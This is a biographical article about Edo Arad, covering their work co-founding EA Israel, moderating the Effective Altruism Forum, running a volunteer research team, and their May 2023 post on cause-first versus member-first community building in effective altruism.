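# Edo Arad: Work in EA Israel and on the Effective Altruism Forum

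## Career in mathematics, EA Israel and Forum moderation

Edo Arad is an Israeli researcher and community organiser with a background in mathematics and computer science. Arad co-founded Effective Altruism Israel (EA Israel), began full-time research there in October 2022, and helped moderate the Effective Altruism Forum for some years. By November 2026 they had left both jobs. Arad now works at a technology company and gives away whatever they do not need to live on.

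Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and puts them into practice. Its members group the world's problems into cause areas, broad fields such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety, and often debate which of them should get additional time and money. Some members work on these problems directly, while others choose earning to give, which means taking a paid job in order to donate a large share of the income.

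Much of the arguing happens on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Forum and the movement's major conferences, and supports local groups. According to CEA's *Meet the team behind the EA Forum* (2019), more than a thousand people then used the site, and two employees ran it. Aaron Gertler looked after the content, and JP Addison, in effect the only developer, adapted code written mostly by the team behind LessWrong, another discussion site.

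EA Israel, the national effective altruism group, runs introductory courses, advises people on careers and tries to make Israeli giving more effective. It began as a volunteer group and started becoming a funded nonprofit in mid-2021. By the end of 2022 it had a team of seven, according to its review of that year (EA Israel, 2023).

### Mathematics and the first years of EA Israel

In an older biography on the Forum, under the username EdoArad, Arad wrote "I'm a mathematician" and said they loved solving problems and helping people. Arad did not mention a degree or university there or explain how they came to effective altruism, and referred readers to LinkedIn for more.

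The mathematics is easier to see in Arad's comments. In a Forum exchange about how much better test results raise people's income, Arad noticed that both sides had made the same mistake. Suppose that a gain of one standard deviation (a common unit for differences in test scores) raises income by 10%. Two such gains should then multiply income by 1.1 twice, a rise of 21% rather than 20%, so the logarithm of income rises linearly with test results. To average several estimates of the effect, one should therefore take the geometric mean of the multipliers, such as 1.1. Arad had at first used the percentages instead, and the corrected answer was a rise of 16.4%. Arad then started a formal proof that the relation holds under reasonable assumptions, accidentally posted the comment too early, and decided that the work was taking too much time. They offered to finish if anyone was interested.

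Arad helped found EA Israel while it was still a volunteer group, and set up a volunteer research team there. For a couple of years, Arad and Cecilia Tilli also led an online group on improving science. Arad contributed to an April Fools' post, "Announcing 'Naming What We Can'!", which Gidi Kadosh, EA Israel's first chief executive, published on the Forum on 1 April 2021. It received 369 points, more than any other post listed under EdoArad from then until March 2024.

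By the end of 2022 Arad was also on EA Israel's board, with Kadosh and two others. The role involved more work than it might have a year or two earlier, because EA Israel introduced quarterly board meetings during 2022 to oversee the organisation. It also began publishing summaries of the meetings and taking questions from the community. The group wanted firmer governance after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large funder of effective altruist projects, collapsed that November.

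### Data science, ALTER and a research grant

Arad's entry in EA Israel's review gives the only dated account of their working life, and it covers only 2022. At the start of that year, Arad joined the data science research team of a technology company, which they described as fun. They also joined the board of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) that year, as what they called "an expert signer".

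ALTER is an Israeli research and advocacy nonprofit whose work ranges from AI to public health. Its director, David Manheim, was on the organising committee of Technion's *AI Safety Israel Conference* in 2022 with Erez Firt, who headed a centre for the humanities and AI at the Technion and the University of Haifa. That year, Manheim and two colleagues also started a campaign to have salt in Israel iodised. According to EA Israel, 85% of pregnant women and 62% of school-age children in the country took in too little iodine in 2017, which can impair neurological development.

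Most of ALTER's known money came from funders close to effective altruism. The EA Forum's topic page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for mathematical work on AI and learning, and over $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds), which pools individual donations and makes grants from them. FTX's Future Fund gave a further $320,000, most of which was returned.

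In October 2022 Arad began working full-time with EA Israel as an independent research and project manager. The work was funded by the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), the part of EA Funds that supports the effective altruism community. EA Israel thanked Arad as a board member, not as one of the six people it named from its 2022 team. The group acts as the legal employer for people with grants from effective altruist funders, and may have done so for Arad.

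Support of this kind was fairly easy to get in 2022 by the standards of grantmaking. In *June 2023*, Barnes and Zhang (2023) reported that EAIF received 595 applications that year, rejected 77 without a full evaluation, and recommended 264 of the remaining 518. The approved grants totaled about $11.3 million, an average of about $43,000 each. In the same report, Max Daniel, who had chaired the fund, warned people considering a funded career break that many find it difficult to work with little outside structure or accountability.

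Arad dealt with that by finding a manager. Shay Ben Moshe, another member of the Israeli community, agreed to manage Arad as a volunteer, and Arad said Ben Moshe helped a lot with choosing between projects and "resolving random challenges". Ben Moshe was also deciding what to do next, having looked for an organisation to found and then begun to consider technical AI safety.

Arad published an initial list of ideas, and in the first months worked mostly on technology entrepreneurship and on helping EA Israel itself. They assessed a startup with Yuval Ginor. Arad and Yossi Tamarov talked to many people in Israel's impact-entrepreneurship scene and set up a long weekly co-working session. By early 2023 Arad wanted to do more prioritization research, which in effective altruism usually means comparing problems or projects to decide where effort or money does the most good. In the older Forum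 biography, which dates from this job, Arad wrote that their main work was evaluating the impact of for-profit technology companies, but that "this changes rapidly". Their job title on the profile was "Doing stuff @ Effective Altruism Israel".

### Moderating the Forum

Arad was a Forum moderator before the EAIF grant and remained one after it began. Their starting date can only be estimated from lists of the other moderators. Some time before CEA launched the current version of the site, its three moderators, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, Denise Melchin and Julia Wise, signed a notice asking for a fourth because Hesketh-Rowe was about to leave. By October 2019 the team was just Wise and Aaron Gertler. Melchin had resigned while CEA was drafting its post about the team. In the Forum version of that post, CEA doubted that it needed a replacement but said it might be interested in a compelling candidate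 outside the American time zones. Arad lives in Tel Aviv and would have fitted that description, but whether they joined this way is a guess. By the end of 2022, CEA counted them among its "long time moderators".

The moderation job that CEA described in 2019 was light. Moderators sorted posts into categories, approved new users and occasionally banned accounts created to share links to pirated films. They hardly ever used their powers against anyone else, because readers dealt with most bad comments through the karma system, by voting them down.

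That changed with the collapse of FTX. Engagement on the Forum rose about tenfold, and moderators' workload rose even more, because the discussions were unusually heated and attracted trolls and spam. The head of CEA's Online team publicly thanked the moderators and singled out Arad, Wise and Gertler for taking substantial time away from "their extremely busy other jobs". Arad had begun the work at EA Israel only weeks earlier.

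The following spring, when CEA was hiring, Lizka Vaintrob, head of the moderation team, wrote in *EA Forum: content and moderator positions* (2023) that active moderators spent about three hours a week on the work, with wide variation, and were paid $40 an hour. In Vaintrob's July 2023 question-and-answer thread, *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?*, CEA staff mentioned that the team also included volunteers.

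Moderators mostly responded to problems that a reader or colleague had flagged, such as a user insulting someone or revealing personal information. A moderator then either replied directly or took the case to the team's private Slack channel, often with a proposed response for the others to check. For anything serious, such as a ban, several people weighed in, and if the case was new they tried to draft a policy that would also cover similar cases. Other people, called facilitators, had by then taken over sorting posts, approving new users and dealing with spam. The Forum removed about 2,550 spam accounts in 2022, up from 806 the year before. This left moderators mostly with judgement calls. Lorenzo Buonanno, who joined the team five days before FTX fell, told Lizka about having to issue a public warning over a comment that Buonanno agreed with and had upvoted.

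The moderators applied the standard summarised in Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, that writing should be kind, relevant to the discussion and honest. *Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Lizka, 2025) contains a part of the team's internal handbook on balancing the need for "a well-tended garden" against the dangers of moderating too much. That part had barely changed in two years, so it is probably close to what the team believed towards the end of Arad's time.

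In the older biography, Arad wrote that being a moderator "mostly means that I care about this forum and about you", and invited readers to ask for help. Much of the decision-making happened on Slack, and several people worked on the difficult cases, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much Arad contributed to any given ruling.

When Arad stopped moderating is as unclear as when Arad started. In the spring of 2023, Lizka named four active moderators, not including Arad. Lizka did not name the team's "advisors", who gave second opinions and helped when there was more to respond to. Arad may well have become one, as Gertler already had. Arad's biography still included the line "I'm a forum moderator" in March 2024 or later, next to the one about full-time work at EA Israel. But people are slow to update biographies, so neither line is strong evidence that the role was current. By November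 2026, Arad had put both roles in the past tense.

### Earning to give

As of November 2026, Arad is earning to give. Animal welfare is their top cause area, and they donate through the Animal Welfare Fund, one of four funds that EA Funds runs. The others cover global health and development, the long-term future, and the infrastructure of the effective altruism movement. Donors pick a cause and let the fund's managers choose the grants. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025.

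The infrastructure fund is the same EAIF that paid for Arad's research in 2022. Arad, who lived on money from EA Funds then, now supplies some of the money it gives out. Arad is still on the boards of EA Israel and ALTER.

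## The volunteer research team at EA Israel

On 18 January 2020, almost three years before they began paid full-time research at EA Israel, Arad announced on the Forum a weekly co-working group where EA Israel volunteers would each work on their own research project. Arad used the word "research" loosely, and a project could end in a Forum post, a suggestion to an existing organisation or a plan for later practical work. Arad hoped to make it easier for newcomers to get into effective altruism and its research, to test a scalable way of running such groups, and to do some good directly.

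### More volunteers than anyone could manage

At the start of 2019, Forum users had argued at length about what to do with promising people who wanted to help but could not get a job at an effective altruist organisation. Arad thought this was arguably a major problem for the whole movement. Many of these people might do more good by earning to give or building skills for later, but that might not satisfy their wish to belong. Arad worried that people who felt left out would become less dedicated. In a recent survey, the movement's leaders had also pointed to a shortage of people moving from moderate to high engagement.

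Arad argued that organisations offered few volunteer places for two reasons. Volunteers need someone to manage and teach them, and organisations had few people who could. It is also hard to tell in advance how good a volunteer will be, so an expert may spend hours on someone who produces little.

Many members also lacked relevant experience. In the 2019 EA Survey, 462 respondents (38%) had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in one or more areas where leaders most often said the movement needed talent. The other 62% had less or none. Still, 462 is a lot of people for a movement with so few jobs, so inexperience can only be part of the explanation.

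Arad thought local groups could help people get involved in effective altruism. Israel had strong researchers in machine learning, game theory, behavioural psychology and cultivated meat, and many people there were curious about effective altruism. But EA Israel struggled to turn casual participants into dedicated members, partly because it could not find enough useful tasks that suited them.

### A list of questions

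Arad began by collecting questions, and on 2 December 2019 they shared *A collection of researchy projects for Aspiring EAs*, which contains a short list of concrete research projects and a guide to other kinds of projects that people could do outside their jobs. Arad wanted to find out whether a list of "stuff I can work on right now" would get more people involved, and whether part-time volunteers without expertise could speed up the movement's research. After talking to many people, they doubted that volunteers could do this, or at least thought it would be very hard to organise, but they intended to try anyway.

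An exchange below the post helps to explain the doubt. A user called trammell suggested taking ideas from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which covers economics and philosophy. Arad had concluded from talking to people there that advancing the agenda would take something like a PhD. A volunteer without that background could explain basic papers or review the literature on one topic. Researchers could also set aside small problems for volunteers, but would have to write up each request and then correct the mistakes in the results. Arad was not sure that this was worth a researcher's time. The list was meant to avoid this difficulty by offering questions that were short, clear and self-contained enough to answer without much expert help.

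Volunteers could benefit from a project even if nobody used its results. Lev Maresca, who was joining the group, wrote, "I don't think that research I do now will save the world", but hoped to build skills, find out whether research was a good fit and develop a passion for it. Another commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, suggested that projects could also help people test their interest in different cause areas.

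### Fridays from ten to three

Before joining a session, each volunteer met Arad one-to-one to choose a project, either from the list or one of their own. This let Arad check that the project suited the group and effective altruism more broadly, and volunteers arrived knowing what they would do. Most would work alone because their interests and expertise varied so much, but they could also form teams. The projects did not strictly have to be research.

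Arad planned to start with a few dedicated people and open the group gradually after several weeks. They wanted this first group to be good at research and fun to be around, so that it would set the culture. Its members might later feel comfortable guiding newcomers, so that Arad would not have to do all the mentoring.

The group was to meet every Friday from 10:00 to 15:00. Several people had told Arad that five hours of effective work a week was about the minimum that justified the effort of sustaining a project. Friday is the first day of the weekend in Israel, and public transport is limited from the evening onwards. Volunteers could work in 25-minute stretches with five-minute breaks. They would also stop for an hour to eat a lunch paid for by CEA and share their progress. Arad expected that most people would find it hard to come every week, and planned to ask for a firmer commitment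 only where others depended on their work.

Volunteers could work on any cause they thought might be a way to do the most good, even one outside the movement's top cause areas. Arad believed that at this early stage it mattered more for people to learn the movement's ways of thinking and get to know its members than to work on its current top causes. Volunteers were usually expected to start by analysing a project's likely impact, then publish the analysis on the Forum or discuss it with others, unless the project was directly related to an organisation's work or answered a request from the community. Someone who arrived with a favourite cause would therefore have to practise comparing it with the alternatives.

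Arad hoped to provide mentoring by placing volunteers at effective altruist organisations and introducing them to local experts. Volunteers could also advise one another. Arad had some research and management experience but did not think an organiser needed it, as long as the right people came and the atmosphere was good.

### Targets for the start of 2021

Arad set two levels for each target. Below "OK", something had probably gone very wrong, and above "great", something had probably gone very right.

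| Measure, up to the start of 2021 | OK | Great |
|---|---|---|
| Core members, attending more than 75% of sessions | 3 | 10 |
| Total members, who had come at least twice and meant to continue | 6 | 30 |
| People going from moderate engagement to dedication because of the group | 1 | 5 |
| Research output | At least one project that each core member is proud of | Five "important outcomes" |

An important outcome could be a small but visible change in the views of some of the movement's leaders or of a significant population. It could also be a tool or information that affected some decision-makers, the correction of a major mistake in a paper or important post, or a contribution to an organisation worth two weeks of an expert's work. Arad added, with a winking emoji, that $2,000 from a 2022 "Impact Prize" might also count.

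The membership targets were ambitious for EA Israel's size. In its strategy for 2020–21, EA Israel counted seven board members and about 18 other active contributors in September 2020. A research team of 30 would have been larger than the two combined.

The research targets were much more modest. Ten core members who each attended three-quarters of a year's sessions, and worked four hours at each, excluding lunch, would put in roughly 1,500 hours. Five contributions, each worth two weeks of expert work, come to about 400 hours. By this rough calculation, which is not Arad's, even a great result would have taken nearly four volunteer hours for each expert hour it replaced. That could still be worthwhile if the volunteers learned a lot or became more committed, and if they used little of anyone else's time.

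Arad thought the worst sign of failure would be that the community had no interest in the team's results. That could happen because Arad communicated them badly or because the team chose poor questions. But Arad thought the most likely reason was that part-time volunteers without expertise would find it very difficult to do interesting research. In that case, the group could admit only experienced researchers, provide more mentoring, ask people for more time or choose easier projects. It could also stop expecting the research to have much impact, and use it mainly to teach people and see who was good at it.

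### Why nobody took a question from the list

Volunteers first had trouble earlier, when they had to choose a question. On 19 April 2020 Michael Aird, then doing research with Convergence Analysis, published *A central directory for open research questions* (2020), which collected all the lists of research questions that Aird knew of, including Arad's. Arad replied, almost certainly the next day, that nobody had yet been in touch to take on a project from their list. Arad had also gone through it in one-to-one meetings with people who wanted to join EA Israel and do research, with "very limited success".

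The meetings are better evidence than the lack of messages, because someone might read a list online and start work without telling its author. The volunteers at the meetings had said they wanted a research project, and Arad was there to help them find one. But volunteers could also bring their own ideas to the Friday group, so its members may have been working on other things.

Aird had seen similar reports before and was no longer surprised, but still did not fully understand them. It seemed to Aird that plenty of important questions did not require very specialised skills, and that plenty of curious people wanted more to do in effective altruism. Aird thought that pay and organisational support would help most of these people, and that many could not manage without such help, but did not see why everyone with some free time would need it.

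Arad's tentative explanation was that even a small contribution to research is hard to make, and that the work can be intimidating and slow. It is also difficult to work alone on someone else's problem. Most people have their own passions and their own view of what matters, so it is unclear to them why "subquestion 3.5.1" should be the one thing they focus on. Arad thought that recognition for good work, a chance to learn or show skills, and the company of other people might make up for these difficulties.

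The Friday group offered company and a chance to learn, but could not promise that anyone was waiting for the results. To address this, Arad next suggested choosing one small research problem and inviting people around the world to work on it together. An organisation would formally say that it wanted the answer, and might offer a prize, not necessarily money. Local groups would help find the first members. Arad was unsure how far this could grow or how much good it would do, but thought it was probably worth testing.

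Arad had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. They had tried to start a local group within the research team to work on questions from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people in a global catastrophe, but that "also didn't work out". So a shared subject and an organisation to aim the work at were not enough to keep a group going in Israel. Arad thought that a global group might still succeed, but they do not seem to have launched one.

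Aird's later experience suggests that the problem was not limited to Arad's list or to Israel. Aird's directory received 163 points, against about 40 for Arad's post, and one reader said they occasionally returned to it when deciding what to research. Yet when Aird later reviewed the directory, he did not know for certain of anyone who had picked a project from it and finished it, which he called "surprising and sad". He drafted a proposal for an editable database of research questions, then dropped the idea and turned to training programmes with good mentors and to helping research organisations grow. This fits Arad's view that people need more than a good question, but it also runs into the shortage of managers and mentors that the volunteer team was supposed to get around.

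Nobody seems to have published figures comparing the team's membership or results with its targets for 2021. The closest source is *EA Israel Progress and Achievements* (Kadosh and sella, 2021), an overview from that May originally written for a potential donor. It reports 34 active members in five reading groups and ten students in a fellowship, but mentions the research team only as a strategy that EA Israel had described on the Forum. If the team had come close to Arad's higher targets, Kadosh and sella would probably have said so.

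The pandemic may be part of the reason. Kadosh and sella noted that attendance at EA Israel's public events stopped growing when it began, and a group that met to work in the same room for five hours would also have been hard to sustain. But EA Israel had similar difficulties with volunteers in general. It wrote in its 2020–21 strategy that most people who approached it had not followed through on the activities that first interested them, and that its biggest bottlenecks were management and funding. It planned to spend part of its first large private donation on small research grants. Arad had mentioned grants in the announcement as a possible remedy if volunteers found it hard to commit.

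### The group on improving science

Arad and Cecilia Tilli also led EAs Improving Science, an online group with monthly meetups and a Slack channel called #metascience. Its members mainly met to discuss how science and academia could do more good, which changes would help most, and whether the subject should become one of effective altruism's top cause areas, so taking part required much less work than finishing a research project.

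Tilli wrote *what would better science look like* during a part-time grant from EAIF to explore work in the field. In it, Tilli distinguished the direction of research from its speed and cost. For example, a funder might improve the direction by moving money to a more useful kind of solar cell, while better peer review might save researchers from wasting time on unreliable results. Tilli thought science should ultimately improve the lives of sentient beings, but warned that faster progress could bring dangerous discoveries sooner.

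Tilli later argued that the direction of research was the more pressing problem. A reform movement was already working on its reliability and efficiency, but reliable answers are of little use if the questions aren't worth asking. Arad and Aird gave Tilli comments on this argument.

In EA Israel's review of 2022, Arad wrote that the group had "a good run, but we mostly let it die out". Many people in effective altruism were still interested in improving science, and Arad hoped to find one to take over the group.

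## Cause-first and member-first community building

On the volunteer research team, people could choose any cause they thought might do the most good. Arad later raised the same issue for the whole movement in *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?*, a Forum post they published in May 2023 after discussing the question with many people at an EA Global conference. Arad asked whether organizers of effective altruist groups should mainly bring others into the most important causes or mainly help members do good in their own way. They described two rather extreme strategies and noted that most people's opinions mix them.

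### Two definitions of effective altruism

Arad based the cause-first strategy on a definition of effective altruism by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Arad loosely paraphrased it as an effort to find the best opportunities to do good, plus a community that brings resources to these opportunities or works on them directly. Organisers who start from this definition should look for the most promising people, persuade them to work on the top causes and help them do it well. They should judge a group by the total impact of the people it reaches. Arad added that MacAskill did not necessarily support this strategy.

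For the member-first strategy, Arad used CEA's guiding principles, which define the community by how its members live: they care about the world, devote much of their lives to helping others, and use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how best to do so. Organisers following this strategy should help members live by these principles and try to spread them until they are common sense. In a footnote, Arad wondered whether spreading the principles was really a separate, "ideas-first" strategy, but left the question for others, or perhaps himself, to work out later.

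Suppose, for example, that a skilled researcher wants to work on AI safety but has no interest in effective altruism. A cause-first organiser would be delighted, because they want more people doing good AI safety work whether or not those people accept the movement's principles. A member-first organiser would rather find someone who understands and accepts the principles, whatever that person later works on or donates to.

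Arad's table of "examples and caricatures" includes these other contrasts:

| | Leaning cause-first | Leaning member-first |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | Target students at high-ranking universities | Reach a broad public with varied messages |
| Careers | Encourage people to change jobs to work on the most pressing problems | Encourage people to do more good on their current path |
| Choosing a cause | Members rely on good research and think less for themselves, but more of them work in high-impact causes | Members think for themselves and get better at doing good, but make more mistakes |
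| Main risk | People cannot find a useful way to contribute to the top causes | Too few people want to contribute to them |

Arad also sorted organisations this way. Among careers organisations, they put 80,000 Hours on the cause-first side and Probably Good on the member-first side.

Arad thought that the movement leaned cause-first, and that this could be the correct choice. They guessed that this approach explained much of the movement's success in promoting neglected causes, such as wild-animal suffering and existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. But they thought it could also lock in the current main causes and make the community less varied. Arad was not sure which strategy was best, and thought that the movement could very likely get the benefits of both most of the time. They were more confident that organisers should consider which way they lean.

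### Could the main causes become locked in?

Will Aldred commented on the post that "lock-out" might be a better name for the danger, since important new causes might never be considered. The movement attracts people who already like its established causes, and it gives the most status to work on AI safety. People with jobs in an established cause also have a personal interest in keeping it a top priority. Aldred had moved from research on nuclear weapons to AI governance partly because he so often ended up defending not working on AI in conversations with other members.

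Another commenter made a quick list, from memory, of support for people changing careers. The list had fellowships, courses, paid retreats and university centres for AI safety and other catastrophic risks, but much less for other causes. The commenter also estimated that about 90% of the movement-building money from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, came from its longtermist team, which focused on the far future.

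One reader did not see why any of this counted against a cause-first strategy, which they thought would include comparing causes without favouring any in advance. Someone replied that in practice people become biased towards the causes they like or understand. The reader answered that this would happen under either strategy. That is probably true, but a group that selects people for their interest in a cause will have fewer members who disagree about it.

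The case for a cause-first strategy also depends on how much causes differ. If work in the best cause does a hundred times as much good as work in an average one, moving someone into it matters far more than helping them do better where they are. According to one commenter, 80,000 Hours leans cause-first because it thinks impact varies more between causes than between projects within them, but a recent analysis by Ben Todd had found smaller differences between causes than people previously thought. Smaller differences would weaken that case and would also reduce the harm of locking in the wrong causes.

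### EA Israel as a test

Arad's example of a member-first group was EA Israel, particularly under Gidi Kadosh. The group's 2020–21 strategy, which Arad commented on before it was published, gives a good idea of what the approach meant in practice.

At first EA Israel deliberately stuck to community building and left direct work, such as research or charity projects, to other organisations. But people kept telling it that they wanted something to do and that the group seemed to be "only talking". It then began offering projects, chosen partly for how they would benefit the volunteers. It favoured projects that helped someone towards the career they wanted, gave newcomers an easy way in or appealed to kinds of people the group lacked. These did not have to be the most useful projects available, because EA Israel thought that people who joined gradually could do more good over a lifetime. Even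 so, one of the strategy's two authors estimated that only about 20% of the group's time went into direct work.

EA Israel also tried not to look like a group for a single cause. If its latest Facebook posts and its next event were all about biological risks, someone who looked at the page for two minutes could easily think the group worked only on those. The group therefore mixed its topics, and introduced AI safety as one of several causes at events on the subject. It used vivid colours because a plain academic design might suggest that only analytical people were welcome.

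By 2022 Kadosh was comparing the group to a service provider and the people who approached it to users. EA Israel's *EAG London 22*, a summary of a talk Kadosh gave that year, gives examples of what a user might want, such as help with a career dilemma or with judging a project's impact. Newcomers had to put a lot of effort into a fellowship before they could see what they were getting from it, so EA Israel added one-off discussions and courses of about four meetings.

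In September 2020, EA Israel had about 25 board members and active contributors. At the end of 2022, it counted about 80 volunteers and 100 highly engaged members, after the community had doubled in size within a year. During 2022, 59 people completed its short courses and about 500 took part in its public events. It also started a programme to help 22 Israeli nonprofits analyse their cost-effectiveness, with 15 to 20 active volunteers from the community. The programme fit the member-first approach, since the nonprofits could use the movement's methods without switching to one of its favoured causes.

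The top causes developed more slowly. Arad admitted that EA Israel had only had a network of people working in AI safety for "the past year or so", and that it was very weak on animal welfare. The group's review of 2022 supports both points. That year, the community first became large enough for smaller groups to form within it. One member ran an AI safety group that held regular reading meetings and entered two hackathons, and EA Israel organised a co-working day for people interested in AI safety. Members could also join Mentaleap, which tried to reduce AI risk by reverse engineering neural networks and had seven permanent members and more than 40 participants. Mentaleap may have been the same AI safety group under another name. EA Israel had held events on animal welfare but was still hoping to start a group in 2023, if it could find someone to lead it.

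The late start in AI safety is weak evidence against the member-first approach, because a community with a few dozen active people could hardly have had a network for every cause. However, the network got help from an organisation that worked on particular causes. ALTER Israel (2022) planned a conference that October to introduce Israeli academics and graduate students to AI safety, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a keynote speaker. By the middle of the next year, ALTER Israel (2023) had begun a fellowship for researchers and hosted a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, for 20 people in Israel who worked on AI safety or were interested in doing so.

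EA Israel's weakness in animal welfare, now Arad's top cause, is harder to explain by the group's size. Israel already had animal rights communities and strong research on cultivated meat, so the group had people to approach. A cause-first group would probably have tried harder to recruit them.

EA Israel was never purely member-first. Its main goal in 2020 was to maximise its long-term impact, and it wanted members who shared the movement's principles even if that kept the group small. For 2023 it aimed to influence at least 20 people a year to move into high-impact work, a target that would suit a cause-first group equally well. After the community had started six organisations in two years, EA Israel had also come to believe that helping people launch high-impact projects was its most valuable activity.

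The group still offers newcomers a wide choice of causes. For a 2027 summit in Tel Aviv, EA Israel plans sessions on AI safety, biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and conflict between great powers. Half of the attendees in 2026 were new to effective altruism.

### Objections from readers

Reading the post made one commenter, Marcus, want the movement to be even more cause-first. Marcus worried that a member-first movement would end up like a religious group whose members support each other and share some doctrines but don't accomplish much. Marcus credited effective altruism with pushing AI safety into the mainstream, starting new charities, winning improvements for animals and saving hundreds of thousands of lives. Marcus thought members mattered too, but mainly because they worked on the causes.

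Someone else thought these achievements supported the member-first side, because they came from several causes, whereas people who now called for a cause-first movement usually meant one focused on AI safety or the long-term future. A community organiser replied that a member-first movement could, in theory, also work only on AI. It would take more work to teach people the general principles and explain how they led to AI, but someone with nothing to offer AI research could then still use the principles elsewhere and feel that they belonged. The movement's past successes are weak evidence for either approach, since people had been using both at once.

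Cornelis, another commenter, answered Marcus with the opposite worry, that a cause-first movement might give too much authority to a small elite, make rapid progress, and then burn out because it treated its members as mere instruments. Recent successes did not reassure Cornelis much about the next few decades or generations. But Cornelis also leaned toward the cause-first approach, and conceded that the movement might need it for now if very powerful AI was close.

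A reader who leaned cause-first gave a more practical reason to develop members' judgement. People who take a high-impact job keep making decisions, at work and about where to work next, and may make poor ones if they never learned to compare their options. The reader also suspected that they preferred cause-first work partly because its results are easier to measure and explain.

Other readers thought parts of the table were misplaced. Arad had listed "Keep EA Small and Weird" as cause-first, but one reader objected that people who say this usually want members to explore strange new causes, and that slow growth also lets newcomers learn the principles from experienced members. Arad agreed about slow growth and admitted that they had perhaps described the cause-first strategy as more top-down than it needed to be.

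An organiser argued that groups could defer to experts under either strategy. A member-first group could simply pass on the recommendations of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, while a cause-first group could bring together people who disagreed with the movement. Arad still expected cause-first groups to defer more, unless they made a strong effort not to. Arad saw a member-first group as gradually pushing people to stay open-minded about causes, while a cause-first group was satisfied once someone was focused on a high-impact cause.

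This explains the distinction better than parts of the table do, but it also makes "member-first" sound like a name for teaching principles. One commenter said that the real contrast was between principles and causes, and Arad mostly agreed. Arad also told the organiser that they were not very happy with their definitions or the table, and hoped others could come up with something better. 80,000 Hours still linked to the post in June 2023 when explaining its relationship with the movement, as did EA Switzerland in its 2024 strategy.

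Conor McGurk, a product manager at CEA commenting in a personal capacity, doubted that most of the mainstream movement leaned cause-first. CEA's main programme for student groups mostly served universities outside the top tier. It also ran online courses that people could join from anywhere and supported broad regional conferences around the world. McGurk acknowledged that CEA had made its handbook more cause-oriented, and thought the distinction was vague enough that many organisations could fit either side.

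Arad answered by going through CEA's programmes. They considered the introductory course arguably cause-first because it followed the handbook. The in-depth course mostly taught methods, and they classed it as member-first. They saw conferences as a mixture and thought the Forum leaned member-first. On this evidence, Arad's terms are more useful for describing a single programme than an organisation as large as CEA.

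The organiser who had raised the point about deference had become more cause-first through experience. They used to focus on the 20 or so people who came most often, and help them increase their impact, often in fairly small ways. Then they realised that some of the people with potentially the biggest impact seldom came to events. Experienced people were often busy and already had friends elsewhere. Yet someone might have a single conversation with the organiser in four years and still move into a more impactful career. The organiser also thought it would be suspicious if the things that made members happiest were the best way to get talented people working on the right problems.

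Arad had asked what changed the organiser's mind, and does not seem to have disputed the answer. But Arad's member-first strategy aims to help people live by the movement's principles, and one good conversation can do that. The organiser's experience is better evidence against spending most of one's time on regulars than against the strategy.

### Newcomers who expect something else

Kadosh cared less about which strategy the movement chose than whether it was open about the choice. In a comment on the post, Kadosh described people who join expecting one thing and find out, after months or even years, that the movement mainly does another. Many then lose interest. The movement has wasted effort on them, and has also missed people who would have liked what it actually does.

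Kadosh had seen this every week at EA Israel before the group changed its strategy and branding. Even afterwards, Kadosh knew of dozens of disappointed members. Some had wanted practical tools for their own social projects but mostly got tools for choosing a cause. Others found the conferences were mostly about AI safety and biosecurity.

CEA's figures for 2023 partly support the complaint about conferences. A third of the main-stage content at EA Global concerned every cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. Existential risk therefore took up about 43% of all main-stage content, which is less than half but three times the share for global health and development.

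Kadosh thought the movement could still run large conferences on AI safety or biosecurity, but as separate events that would also attract professionals from outside the movement. In another Forum discussion, Kadosh went further and suggested giving each cause its own brand, while effective altruism focused on teaching its tools and principles.

### CEA's principles-first position

CEA calls its approach "principles-first", and Forum users often contrast this with "cause-first" movement building, by which they mean promoting the particular causes that an organiser thinks are most important, such as AI safety. Arad uses "cause-first" slightly more broadly, to include the search for the best causes.

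Zach Robinson, then CEA's new chief executive, explained in August 2024 that CEA would promote four principles above any cause. The principles are that people should care how many others they help, look for the truth instead of defending their own ideas, help those who need it most even if they are distant or different, and accept that limited time and money force them to choose. Robinson argued that a community built on such principles can change direction as the world changes, and can attract people whom no single cause would have reached. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, but he was persuaded only after long talks with people in the movement who shared the same principles.

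This resembles Arad's member-first strategy in what it teaches, but CEA has a different view of whom it works for. Robinson described the community as CEA's "team, not its customers", whereas Kadosh had encouraged organisers to think of people as users. In March 2025, CEA wrote that it existed to serve the world rather than the effective altruism community, and would accept friction with members if that served the greater good. It expected helping the community to nearly always be its best way to do good.

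CEA also confirmed then that it would stay principles-first in 2025 and 2026 "rather than becoming an AI org", and made growth its priority. A year later, Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie (2026) repeated the commitment in *Building sustainable momentum*. They reported that participation in CEA's programmes had grown by 20–25% at every level of involvement, exceeding targets of 7.5–10%, and set a goal of 10–15% growth for 2026.

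CEA is principles-first but not neutral between causes. Robinson acknowledged in 2024 that AI safety received more attention than any other cause, and expected that to continue. One reason was that most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team focused on risks from new technology. Another was that CEA listened to leading people in the movement, many of whom favoured work on existential risk. Robinson worried that their views then influenced whom CEA invited to the next leaders' meeting, which would reinforce the same priorities. This is much like the lock-in Arad had warned about.

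Students who care only about AI safety may no longer need an effective altruist group. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruist groups on university campuses. That could leave the remaining groups freer to teach principles, but it could also leave them with fewer members.

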